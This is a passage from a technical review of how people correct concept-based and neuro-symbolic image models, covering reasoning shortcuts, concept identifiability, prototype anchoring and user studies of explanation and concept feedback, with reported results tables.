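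The method can also add or delete training images, so a single case that a user corrects after deployment can be added to the training data and have a lasting effect on the model. To delete a whole concept, the method sets the corresponding weights to zero, estimates how the remaining weights would adapt, and then drops the empty entries.

On a data set of knee X-rays, correcting concept labels took 2.4 minutes and gave an F1 score of 0.881, while retraining took 298 minutes and gave 0.883. Lin and colleagues also tested whether errors build up over repeated edits. They corrupted 10% of the bird data and repaired it in ten steps, each starting from the previous approximation. When they corrupted class labels, accuracy rose from about 77.3% to 79.6% and ended within 0.2 points of full retraining. When they corrupted concepts, a gap with full retraining remained but did not grow.

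For shortcuts, however, an edit should not aim to imitate ordinary retraining. In the experiments of Enouen and Galhotra, the model came to rely on the background again during retraining, and an edit that imitated retraining perfectly would produce the same result within minutes. The tests of Lin and colleagues don't show whether this happens, because they deleted concepts at random or by their influence on the prediction, not because they were confounders. Influence functions could presumably also approximate training on reweighted data, which would combine their speed with the protection that reweighting provides.

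Deleting a concept can also limit how much a model improves when people later correct individual cases. In the robot pictures of Skirzyński and colleagues, the concept module detected knees no better than chance, although knees were relevant to the label. Forcing the weight of "has knees" to zero made the model more accurate without human corrections. But "has knees" was also the concept that needed correction most often. When the correct values replaced all the predicted concept values, the model that still used knees gained about 8 points and overtook the model without knees, which gained only 1 or 2. A concept that a model recognizes badly can still be useful once someone supplies the right value.

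## When correct labels and sound rules still leave concepts with the wrong meaning

Forbidding or deleting a concept works as intended only if the concept's symbol means what the user thinks it means. Correct labels don't guarantee this, even when the model reasons with the true rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task called MNIST-SumParity, in which a model has to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. The concept module reads each digit from an image, and a fixed rule adds the two numbers and checks whether the result is odd.

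Suppose a model must label the sum of two digits as odd or even, and its concept module reads every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0. Given 3 and 2, the model adds 1 and 0 and gets 1 instead of 5, but both sums are odd, so the label is correct. The model labels every pair correctly, even though it reads 3 and 7 as the same digit, because whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd.

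### Why the labels can't decide

Let $x$ be the pair of images, $c$ a possible reading of the two digits, $y$ the label and $\beta$ the fixed rule. The probability that the model gives to a label is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c:\,\beta(c)=y}p(c\mid x),$$

the total probability of all readings that lead to this label. Both (3, 2) and (1, 0) lead to "odd". If the model moves its probability from one to the other, the total stays the same, and so does the training loss. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain that unlimited training data would not help. If several combinations of concepts lead to the same label, and the network is flexible enough to learn any reading, the labels cannot single out the right one.

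A reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the labels as well as possible with concepts that differ from the true ones. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), whose paper shares the main title *Right for the Right Reasons* with that of Ross and colleagues, write this as

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\max_{\theta'}\mathcal L(\theta')\quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C\mid X)\neq p^*(G\mid X).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal L$ for the average log-probability of the correct labels. The model's concepts are $C$, and the true ones are $G$.

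MNIST-SumParity has millions of such shortcuts. If the concept module looks at each image separately and always reads the same digit the same way, each of the ten digits can be read as any of the five digits of the same parity, which gives $5^{10}$ readings that fit all the labels. Another $5^{10}$ read every odd digit as even and every even digit as odd, and these also fit because the two errors in a pair cancel out. Only one of these 19,531,250 readings is correct.

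A model that also has to learn the rule has even more freedom. For the digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a given rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. (The count above would give 179 instead of 64, so theirs may rest on a further restriction.)

Models do learn these shortcuts in training. Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, a system that combines a neural concept module with logical rules, and gave it the true rule. Its F1 score was 0.99 on the labels but 0.43 on the digits. Two systems that learned the rule themselves scored 0.94 and 0.99 on the labels but only 0.07 on the digits, even after the researchers matched symbols to digits as favorably as possible.

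The score of 0.07 matches the odd-or-even reading, if it is an average over the ten digits. A model that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 finds all the zeros, but only a fifth of the zeros it reports are real, so its F1 for 0 is one third. Its F1 for 1 is also one third, and the other eight digits score zero, which gives an average of 0.07. The team's measure of how far a model merges concepts also implies that both systems used only two of the ten symbols.

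### When the data do fix the meaning

If the label is the sum rather than its parity, two images of the same digit $d$ have the label $2d$. The concept module assigns both images the same number, which must be $d$ for the sum to match the label. When the training data include such pairs for every digit, no shortcut is left, and DeepProbLog's score on the digits rises to 0.99.

The training pairs matter as much as the rule. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the only training pairs are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A module could read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out, because 5 can now only be read as 5, and the other three digits follow.

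Bortolotti and colleagues proved a general result about when concepts are identifiable, meaning that a perfect fit to the labels guarantees the right concepts. It covers models that learn the rule as well, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The image determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The model can't become more certain of a label by hedging between concepts that lead to different labels.

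Under these assumptions, it is enough to check the readings that always treat the same true concepts the same way. If none of them is a shortcut, then no model that mixes readings is a shortcut either, and every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and rule.

Concepts can be "intended" in this sense and still have the wrong names. A model could use the symbol "7" for every 3, as long as its learned rule treats "7" as a three. Its predictions would be right for the right reasons, but a user who forbade "7" would actually forbid 3. Someone still has to match the symbols to names, for example by looking at labeled images. If the rule is fixed in advance and no shortcuts exist, the names are correct too.

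*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways of reassigning meanings that leave every constraint satisfied. In its example, a model has to match four kinds of image, here called A to D, with the digits 0 to 3. The constraints are A + D = 3 and B + C = 3, and the intended solution is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3. Swapping the values of B and C breaks neither constraint. Eight assignments satisfy both constraints, so seven are shortcuts.

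This suggests testing a task by exchanging two digits throughout a valid solution and checking whether the solution is still valid. MNIST-SumParity fails the test because exchanging 3 and 5 leaves the sum's parity unchanged. But a task can pass the test and still have shortcuts. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, three kinds of image represent the digits 0, 1 and 2, and each digit must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two digits breaks a constraint, but replacing each digit with the next gives 1, 2, 0, which is also valid.

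Takemura and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In practice, their search took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks. For four of these it stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts, including both benchmarks on driving. (For the driving tasks they used only a few synthetic examples, and a full training set would rule out some of these shortcuts.)

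### A correction aimed at the wrong symbol

Marconato and colleagues use a driving example to show what a shortcut does to explanations. A car has to stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If its concept module reports a red light whenever either is present, the car always acts correctly, but when it stops for a pedestrian, the explanation gives a red light as the reason. A user who looks at the picture can notice the mistake, unless there is also a red light. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concept module in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

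A correction like "never gray" has the same weakness. In the class with the gray cubes, a concept module trained only on class labels may have learned to use "cube" to mean "gray cube". The explanation then gives high scores to "large" and "cube" and none to "gray". This looks correct, so the user approves it, but the model still depends on the color.

Or suppose the module has swapped the names "gray" and "brown". The labels of this class can't prevent that, because color isn't part of its definition. The rule "never gray" then stops the model from using brown, but the model can still use gray as a shortcut. Forbidding the whole color category would still work, because that covers gray under either name. It would not help if the information about gray were encoded in "cube".

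Correction could also cause this kind of error. If the concept module keeps learning while the user's penalty applies to "gray", information about gray still helps the model predict the class labels. The model can avoid the penalty and keep using that information by encoding it in "cube". Stammer and colleagues avoided this risk because their concept module had learned from labeled objects beforehand.

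### Three failures and the feedback that reaches them

A model with the right label can thus go wrong by using the wrong concept or by misreading a concept. It can also give an explanation that does not reflect its computation. All three could occur in a scene with a large gray cube. In principle, a user could tell them apart by changing the cube's color to blue and leaving everything else alone:

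| Failure | What happens when the gray cube turns blue | Feedback that can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the wrong concept | Only the color entry changes, but the class changes too. "Gray" had a high score. | Forbidding "gray", or adding training images with cubes of other colors |
| The model misreads a concept | The "cube" entry changes along with the color. | Concept labels or labeled example images |
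| The explanation doesn't reflect the computation | Only the color entry changes, but the class changes too. "Gray" had no score. | Removing the color entries from the input, or adding images with cubes of other colors |

Marks on an explanation can't correct a misread concept, because the reasoning module receives the wrong symbol regardless of its weights. They also help little when the explanation is unfaithful, for example when Integrated Gradients fails to show the influence of an absent concept. Concept labels don't help in that case either, because the table of concepts is already correct.

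Concept labels also do not stop a model from using the wrong concept. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that if two concepts almost always occur together, the reasoning module can use either one, even if the concept module recognizes both perfectly. The gray color of the large cubes is this kind of confounder.

They demonstrated the problem with a biased version of MNIST-SumParity. The training set contained only odd–odd, even–even and odd–even pairs, and the test set added even–odd pairs. A model can fit the training data by reading even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second from the first. This gives the correct label for every training pair, but it gives −1 for even–odd pairs, whose correct label is 1.

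The team trained a concept bottleneck model on these pairs with different kinds of help. In the table, "rule examples" are true digits paired with the right label, which train only the reasoning module:

| Help during training | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule examples | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels for all digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

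A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, so the model was consistently applying a wrong rule. Labeling all the digits fixed only part of the problem and rule examples alone did not help, so the model needed both. Even with both, the reasoning module scored only 0.69 when the team tested it separately on the true digits of even–odd pairs, and its scores varied widely between runs.

### Labels for some of the concepts

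The most direct way to correct misread concepts is to label them. Marconato and colleagues explain that, in the worst case, this means labeling every combination of concepts. A flexible network could learn to read the labeled combinations correctly and still misread the rest. A network that processes each digit or object separately is less able to do this, because what it learns about a 3 in one pair also applies to a 3 in any other pair.

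Labeling only some concepts may achieve little. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the label is the sum of two digits and the training set contains only certain pairs, both even or both odd. They labeled every 4 and every 9 and trained three neuro-symbolic systems, whose F1 scores for the digits were 0.01, 0.12 and 0.22. When the training also rewarded the systems for spreading their predictions over all ten digits, two improved to 0.96 and 0.98, while the third reached only 0.31.

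Choosing carefully which concepts to label also helps. Marconato and colleagues' BEARS method trains several concept modules on the same task and rewards differences between their concept predictions. These predictions must still match when the labels and the rule fix a concept's meaning, but they tend to differ when the meaning is left open, which shows where a person's answer is most useful. Asking about these concepts worked better than relying on the uncertainty of a single model, which is often confident about concepts it gets wrong.

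### One labeled image per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia use a few labeled images as anchors. For each concept category, a network turns an image $x$ into a vector $z$. The prototype $p_c$ of a concept is the average vector of its labeled images, and the probability of the concept depends on how close the image is to it:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert z-p_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-\lVert z-p_{c'}\rVert^2)}.$$

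The sum is over the concepts in the same category. Like the iCSN's prototype slots, each of these prototypes is one vector that stands for a whole concept, but these prototypes have names from the start.

During training, the network learns to classify the labeled images by their nearest prototype and to satisfy the rule on the unlabeled ones. If an unlabeled pair has the sum 10, the digits 3 and 7 satisfy the rule just as well as 8 and 2. The distances to the prototypes determine which is favored, because training pulls an image that is already close to the prototype for 3 more strongly toward that prototype than toward the one for 8. In an ordinary network, only the rule guides learning on unlabeled images, even if a few labeled ones are available.

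The table gives the F1 scores for the concepts with DeepProbLog. For comparison, Andolfi and Giunchiglia also used the labeled images in a more ordinary way, to pre-train the concept module:

| Task | Labeled images | No concept labels | Pre-training | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic (patterns of colored shapes) | 9 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
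| BDD-OIA (driving scenes) | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With prototypes, one labeled image per digit was enough for the model to read the digits almost perfectly. Pre-training on the same images worked much less well, even though it also used more than 150 altered copies of them. On the colored shapes, pre-training did nearly as well as the prototypes, so most of the gain there came from the labels themselves.

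The method largely failed on the driving scenes, which are the closest of the three to a real application. Its score of 0.16 was twice the baseline, but the standard deviation was 0.15. The prototypes did reduce how much the model merged different concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labeled image per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labeling that concept everywhere, provided that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. Handwritten digits nearly meet this condition, but a concept like "obstacle on the road" covers things that look nothing alike.

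The method also depends on having an example of every concept. Kand-Logic has only six concepts, three shapes and three colors. When the labeled images lacked one concept, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and when they lacked two, it fell to 0.42.

### Soft symbol grounding

In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method, the rule has to take the form of a differentiable loss, which someone must design for each task. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, replace this loss with a stored list of solutions. For a pair of digits with the sum 10, the list contains the nine possible pairs from (1, 9) to (9, 1). Their system, Soft-PNet, keeps the prototypes, again with one labeled image per concept, and uses them to weight the solutions:

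$$w_j=\frac{p(c^{(j)}\mid x)^{1/\gamma}}{\sum_l p(c^{(l)}\mid x)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Here $p(c^{(j)}\mid x)$ is the probability of solution $j$ according to the prototypes, and a smaller $\gamma$ concentrates the weight on the most probable solutions. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 7, and the system considers only two solutions. If the prototypes give (3, 7) a probability of 0.20 and (8, 2) a probability of 0.05, the weights at $\gamma=1$ are 0.8 and 0.2. The network then trains toward reading the first image as a 3 with a probability of 0.8, which moves that image closer to the prototype for 3 and widens the gap between the next weights. When there are too many solutions to list, the system works with a sample and keeps replacing some of the sampled solutions with others that also fit the label.

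Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with an earlier version of soft grounding that has no labeled images and with the prototype method of 2025. The table shows the percentage of concepts each system read correctly:

| Task | Soft grounding without anchors | Prototypes with a rule-based loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3 | 85.4 | 96.4 |
| Visual Sudoku (4 × 4 boards) | 31.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
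| Kand-Logic | – | 91.5 | 90.3 |

Without anchors, the system correctly classified about 76% of the Sudoku boards as valid or invalid but misread two thirds of the digits. A valid board stays valid if all the 1s and 2s swap places, so the system can't learn from the labels which digit is which.

The 85.4% for prototypes on MNIST-EvenOdd comes from a rerun of the 2025 method, for which Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98%. The rerun had a standard deviation of 17 points, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that ended in a shortcut. A single labeled image per digit therefore makes a shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out.

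They also removed parts of Soft-PNet to see which ones mattered on the Sudoku boards. They call the loss of the anchors the most damaging, but considering only one solution at a time lowered accuracy more. Without the anchors, the system still read 90.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 73.0% when it kept the anchors but considered only one solution at a time. Neither version could judge the boards reliably, with accuracies of 60% and 51% respectively.

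### How few labels are enough?

One objection to all these remedies is that they use concept labels, which neuro-symbolic training was supposed to make unnecessary. Learning from class labels and a known rule is attractive because nobody has to describe what is in each image. Labeling ten digits takes little work, but labeling 21 concepts in each of 126 driving scenes takes 2,646 judgments, and those labels helped very little.

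Takemura and colleagues give the best argument that a few labels may suffice. In their puzzle with four kinds of image, two answers determine all four values. If the first answer is that A is 0, then D must be 3, which leaves 1 and 2 for B and C. If the second is that B is 1, then C is 2. With $r$ possible values and $k$ shortcuts, a person has to answer at least $\log_r(k+1)$ questions, rounded up. This minimum grows slowly with $k$, so even thousands of shortcuts might require only a few answers.

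This is a minimum, and a weak rule can require many more answers. In MNIST-SumParity, there are $2\times5!\times5!=28{,}800$ readings in which each digit has its own symbol, so the minimum is five answers. But the rule can't distinguish one odd digit from another, so a person has to identify four of the five odd digits before the fifth can be inferred. The same goes for the even digits, which makes eight answers, only two fewer than naming all ten digits. On one of the driving benchmarks, the repair procedure of Takemura and colleagues removed the shortcuts only after it had fixed the meaning of all 21 outputs.

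Each answer in these counts also names a whole group of images, as when a user of *Neural Concept Binder* names a cluster. If the network has grouped 3s with 7s, no name for that group is right.

A user who wants to say "never gray" could still need only a little extra work. CLEVR has eight colors, so one labeled object of each color would be enough to anchor the category if the colors form clean clusters. But if the only labeled cube is gray, it fits "gray cube" as well as "cube", and the model could learn the confounder as part of the concept. Labeling a few cubes in different colors would avoid this, but the user would first have to suspect that color is the confounder.

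## What human users and language models supply as feedback

In most of the experiments described so far, the user was a program with access to the true labels or rules, so it could always identify what needed correcting. People can overlook a confounder, misread an explanation or lose interest. Most studies with human users are small, and many cover only a single step, such as judging an explanation or correcting a concept.

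### Judging a model by its explanations

Teso and Kersting tested the judging step with a questionnaire when they introduced CAIPI. They asked 17 undergraduates from a deep learning course to watch a program learn to classify three-by-three-pixel black-and-white images. The students knew the right rule, that an image is positive if both top corners are white.

They saw three sessions of five rounds each, with the same images and the same predictions every time (three wrong, then two right). The first session had no explanations. In the other two, the program highlighted the two pixels that mattered most. These were the top corners from the fourth round of the second session onward, but the explanations in the third session never reached the right rule. The table shows how many of the 17 students answered yes:

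| Question | No explanations | Explanations reach the right rule | Explanations stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify images correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

The explanations moved the students' opinions in the right direction. In the third session, most students also stopped believing that the system classified correctly, although its predictions were the same as before. Their doubt seems reasonable, since two right answers are weak evidence and a wrong rule will probably fail eventually.

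But this was an easy case, with nine pixels and a rule that everybody knew. The students apparently saw the sessions in the same order, so the good explanations in the second may have made the third look worse. They also didn't correct anything, so the study shows that people can recognize a wrong reason when they know the right one, but not that they can supply useful feedback.

People who don't know the answer may react differently. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 participants identified biological species in images with help from a model. Adding explanations to the model's predictions did not make participants significantly more accurate, but it led them to copy the predictions more often, including the wrong ones.

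### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct the concepts of a bottleneck model. Participants moved a slider for each concept, and the model recalculated its prediction.

In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis, which was right for 70% of these images, and its clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Half also saw visual explanations.

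In the second study, 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack with a model that suggested moves in all but the first game. Its concepts described the cards, for example the total of the player's hand. Some players got a model that chose the best move in 98.9% of test cases, and others got one that managed only 81.3%. The table shows how often the players themselves chose the best move:

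| What the players had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Move, concepts and sliders: did not use the sliders | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Move, concepts and sliders: used them | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| All of these and visual explanations: did not use the sliders | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| All of these and visual explanations: used them | 83.4 | 86.6 |

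Seeing the concepts helped players choose better moves (p = 0.042). Using the sliders made no significant difference. With the less accurate model, players who used the sliders did better, but they chose whether to use them, so they may have been more careful players.

Experts who made corrections were right in 78.6% of cases, and those who made none were right in 78.0%. Accuracy was higher with visual explanations (81.7% against 75.0%), but each group had only six people, so the difference could be due to chance. Every expert used the model, so the study can't show whether the model improved their diagnoses.

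### How far did people rely on the model?

The experts agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 77.5% of cases. Since the model was right in 70% of cases and the experts in 78.3%, the experts must have agreed with about half of its wrong diagnoses and rejected about a tenth of its correct ones. When the experts changed no concepts, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign of excessive trust. It may be, but experts and models can also agree because they find the same images difficult.

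The Blackjack players agreed with the model in 86.7% of the moves where they used the sliders and 77.1% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, which did not always bring greater accuracy. They counted a player as agreeing if the move matched any of the model's predictions, before or after a change to the concepts, so players who used the sliders had more predictions to agree with. If only the first prediction counts, players agreed in 76.7% of the moves where they used the sliders, almost the same as without them. A player could also have adjusted the concepts until the model recommended the move they already had in mind.

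Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, as did 23 of the 52 players who had them. Participants generally intervened less often as they gained experience, although among experts without visual explanations the number of interventions fell at first and later recovered. Fading novelty could explain some of this decline. But when the model had the cards wrong, Blackjack players kept making about two changes per move, so they seem to have learned where corrections were needed.

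Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction only if the participant moved a concept once, to a value close to "absent" or "present". About half of the experts' 93 changes and two thirds of the players' 243 did not qualify, and many of these were probably attempts to see how the model would react. A system that trained on every slider movement would also learn from changes that the user never meant as feedback.

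People's corrections also helped the model less than expected from simulated ones. They usually made the concept values more accurate, but the model's predictions mostly stayed as good as before or got worse. The less accurate Blackjack model was the main exception. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weighted the concepts differently from the people who corrected them, and a slider doesn't let people correct that weighting.

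### Correcting an explanation in conversation

Users can say in ordinary language what is wrong with a model's reason. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, built an agent that learns to recognize toy trucks by talking to a teacher. At the start, the agent knows no types of truck and recognizes truck parts imperfectly. It stores general rules in one memory and examples of what each concept does and doesn't look like in another.

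If the teacher shows the agent a missile truck and asks what it is, and the agent answers "dump truck", the teacher corrects the label. The agent then stores the image as an example of "missile truck" and a counterexample for "dump truck".

The teacher then asks the agent to explain its answer. If the agent has no rule to cite, it replies that it can't. The teacher learns from this that the agent is missing knowledge, and says that missile trucks have rocket launchers and dump trucks have dumpers. The agent adds both rules to its memory. From the next image on, it searches for these parts, and finding a dumper makes "dump truck" more probable.

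Now suppose the agent makes the same mistake again. This time it can explain its answer by pointing to the part of the truck it took for a dumper. The teacher replies that the part is not a dumper, and the agent stores it as a counterexample. The agent does not change its rule, because the rule was right.

The teacher can tell from the explanation whether a rule is missing or the agent has misread a concept. If the part really is a dumper, the rule may not distinguish two types of truck. The teacher then points out that container trucks also have dumpers and that the two types have different cabins.

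Each reply takes effect immediately because the agent doesn't retrain a network. It recognizes a part by comparing the part's image features, which come from a fixed vision model, with those of the stored examples. A probabilistic program then combines the result with the rules.

Park and colleagues counted the agent's mistakes over 120 trucks and repeated the experiment with 30 random sequences. In one version, the teacher corrected only the labels. A second version added the rules, and a third also let the agent explain itself and the teacher correct the explanation. With four types of truck that differ only in their load, the agent made the fewest mistakes in the third version and the most in the first.

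A harder task had five types and two similar-looking cabins. When the agent started with poor part recognition, it performed worse when given rules without explanations than when only its labels were corrected, probably because the rules made it depend on cabins that it kept confusing. Correcting the explanations as well made it perform slightly better than correcting labels alone.

The benefit of correcting explanations depended on how accurately the agent recognized parts at the start. According to the extended version of the paper (2024), corrections reduced mistakes significantly compared with rules alone when initial accuracy was about 75% (p = 0.015) or 89% (p = 0.005), but not when it was about 98% (p = 0.187).

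The teacher in these experiments was a program that followed a fixed flowchart and never stated a wrong rule. Human users are less systematic. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people respond to conversational agents, found that people often give feedback without the detail needed to act on it, and sometimes start over instead of correcting the agent. If a user said only "That's wrong", the truck agent would not learn which part it had misread, and the method depends on that information.

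### Rules about unfamiliar parts

The same team extended the approach to building trucks in *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026). The agent starts with no concepts for the parts or the trucks. When the teacher uses a new word, such as "dumper", the agent creates a concept for it. If it can't find such a part, it asks whether there is one on the table, and the teacher points to it, giving the agent an example of the concept.

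Some combinations of parts fit together but break a convention. For example, an agent building a dump truck may try to attach a yellow chassis center, the middle piece of the frame. The teacher interrupts and asks what it was trying to join. The agent names both parts correctly, so the problem is a missing rule. The teacher points to a red piece and explains that the colored parts of a dump truck must not be yellow. The agent translates the sentence into a logical constraint and makes a new plan.

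Without the sentence, the red piece could mean that dump trucks need a red center or that no truck may have a yellow one. The rule settles both points and covers every colored part of a dump truck.

Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy compared the agent with two versions that learned from less informative feedback, over 30 sequences of 40 building tasks. One version learned only the names of the parts. The other also remembered individual corrections, such as not to use a blue cabin of one type when a red one of another type is available. Remembering these corrections did not reliably help, but the full agent's general rules clearly reduced errors. All three versions recognized the parts about equally well, so the gain came from better planning.

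The simulator gave the agent the exact outlines and positions of all objects, and the conversation again followed a fixed protocol. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much effort it would take to teach such an agent in a real workshop. It does show that one general statement, if true, can be more useful than a list of specific corrections.

### Editing the same rules as the model

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave real users this kind of control over a model's rules. Their system, CoExplain, explains a neural network as a decision tree, a flowchart of tests such as "age at least 40". Users can edit the flowchart, and the system converts it back into a network.

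Each test becomes a pair of neurons, one for yes and one for no. If two tests must both hold, and do so to degrees $p$ and $q$, the network combines them as $\max(0,\,p+q-1)$. Degrees of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give 0.7. Further training can then improve the user's rules by moving the thresholds or rearranging the tests. In the second case it minimizes

$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\lambda_b L_{\text{behavior}}+\lambda_t L_{\text{topology}}.$$

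The first term measures errors on the training labels. The second penalizes predictions that differ from those of the user's flowchart, and the third penalizes changes to its structure. Users set the two weights with sliders and can accept all, some or none of the suggested changes.

In the study, 43 participants from a university worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five attributes. Chen and colleagues trained the model on one part of the data and gave participants a "guideline" rule derived from another part, so that the model and the participants would disagree. One group could only read the model's rules, a second wrote and edited rules alone, and a third edited them with CoExplain's suggestions. Participants also predicted the model's decisions.

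| Measure | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's decisions predicted correctly, income (%) | 77.1 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| The same, house prices | 61.9 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| The same, heart disease | 74.4 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| Model accuracy on its original kind of data (%) | 78.9 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| Model accuracy on the guideline's kind of data (%) | 49.5 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
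| Changes needed to turn the model's rules into the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time per task (minutes) | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

People who edited the rules were much better at predicting what the model would do. This is partly because the model now followed rules they had written themselves, so the result doesn't show that they would understand someone else's model better. Editing alone lowered the model's accuracy on the original data. The suggestions recovered about half of that loss and halved the editing time.

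Lower accuracy on the original data is a loss only if those data represent the intended task. The researchers had decided which data did when they handed out the guideline. Some participants still rejected the guideline because its logic didn't make sense to them. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic.

(The paper says that chance decided who joined which group. But the 14 people who edited alone seem to be the same 14 who had taken part in an earlier study to design the tool.)

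Chen and colleagues also estimated how much labeling the same improvement would take. On the heart disease data, ordinary fine-tuning needed 148 labeled cases to match CoExplain, which would take about 16 minutes at 6.6 seconds per label. The labels came from the guideline rule and contained no human errors, so matching CoExplain with human labels might take longer. But the attributes were already in a table, whereas users of an image classifier would also have to check whether its concepts were right.

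### Mistaken and inconsistent feedback

The effect of a wrong correction depends on the method. Friedrich and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with decoy squares, using masks that were correct, covered only part of the square, or were arbitrary. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an uncorrected network:

| Method | Correct masks | Partial masks | Arbitrary masks |
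|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| RBR, a penalty based on influence functions | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP, another penalty on explanations | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| CAIPI's altered copies | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

The penalties worked well with partial masks, but CAIPI did not, because its copies still contained part of the square. Arbitrary masks ruined RBR's training but hardly affected the gradient penalty or CAIPI. Strangely, CDEP improved the network just as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, so a gain in accuracy with CDEP does not prove that the network has followed the user's feedback.

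Friedrich and colleagues also found that the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks, which makes careful feedback more practical. But arbitrary masks are an easy test, since unrelated errors tend to cancel out. People's mistakes often come from shared beliefs, so many users could mark the same relevant feature as irrelevant, and asking more users would not help. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to corrections from non-experts, but this weakens their good corrections too.

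Wrong or conflicting feedback can do more harm as an explicit rule than as a penalty. The building agent treats a rule like "no yellow parts" as binding, so if the teacher was wrong, the agent will refuse every yellow part from then on. If one teacher demands red fenders and another forbids them, the agent would presumably leave the fenders off and ask for a part that satisfies both. Park and colleagues assumed that the teacher's rules were correct, so their experiments don't show how the agent would recover from a wrong one.

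Teso and colleagues list two relevant design principles from Todd Kulesza and colleagues. A system should always honor feedback, because users may stop giving it if nothing happens, and the system should make changes easy to reverse. Honoring all feedback is risky if the changes are hard to reverse. Deleting a rule or restoring a row in a table is simple, but undoing a correction that has already changed a network's weights may require retraining the network.

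### Can a language model do the reviewing?

A language model could review far more explanations than a person. The evidence so far is thin, and GPT-4's mixed results with the Sudoku concepts show that its corrections can also do damage. Chen and colleagues used a language model to suggest edits to the income rules, but only as a demonstration. They warn that such models can invent explanations and may not follow the user's reasoning consistently.

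Having a person approve each suggestion is a useful safeguard only if that person is prepared to refuse. In the CoExplain study, participants accepted 89.7% of the suggested edits. Many of these edits were probably good, but one participant, after CoExplain kept rejecting their rule on the age of houses, decided that perhaps they should just follow the AI.

### Confounders that nobody expects

Most of these studies told participants what was right. The students knew the rule about the corners, and Chen and colleagues gave participants a guideline. In the Proto-RSet study, people knew they were looking for colored squares, and many still gave poor feedback. The dermatologists had to rely on their own knowledge, but nobody asked them to look for a confounder. It is therefore still unclear how often people would notice a confounder without a hint.

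Friedrich and colleagues found such a case by accident. They trained a network to ignore the colored patches in some photographs of skin lesions. The explanations then highlighted the patches less, although test accuracy stayed at about 88%. But the new explanations highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which the team had not considered a confounder. The team had masks only for the patches, and it noticed the corners only because it looked at the explanations again after the first correction.
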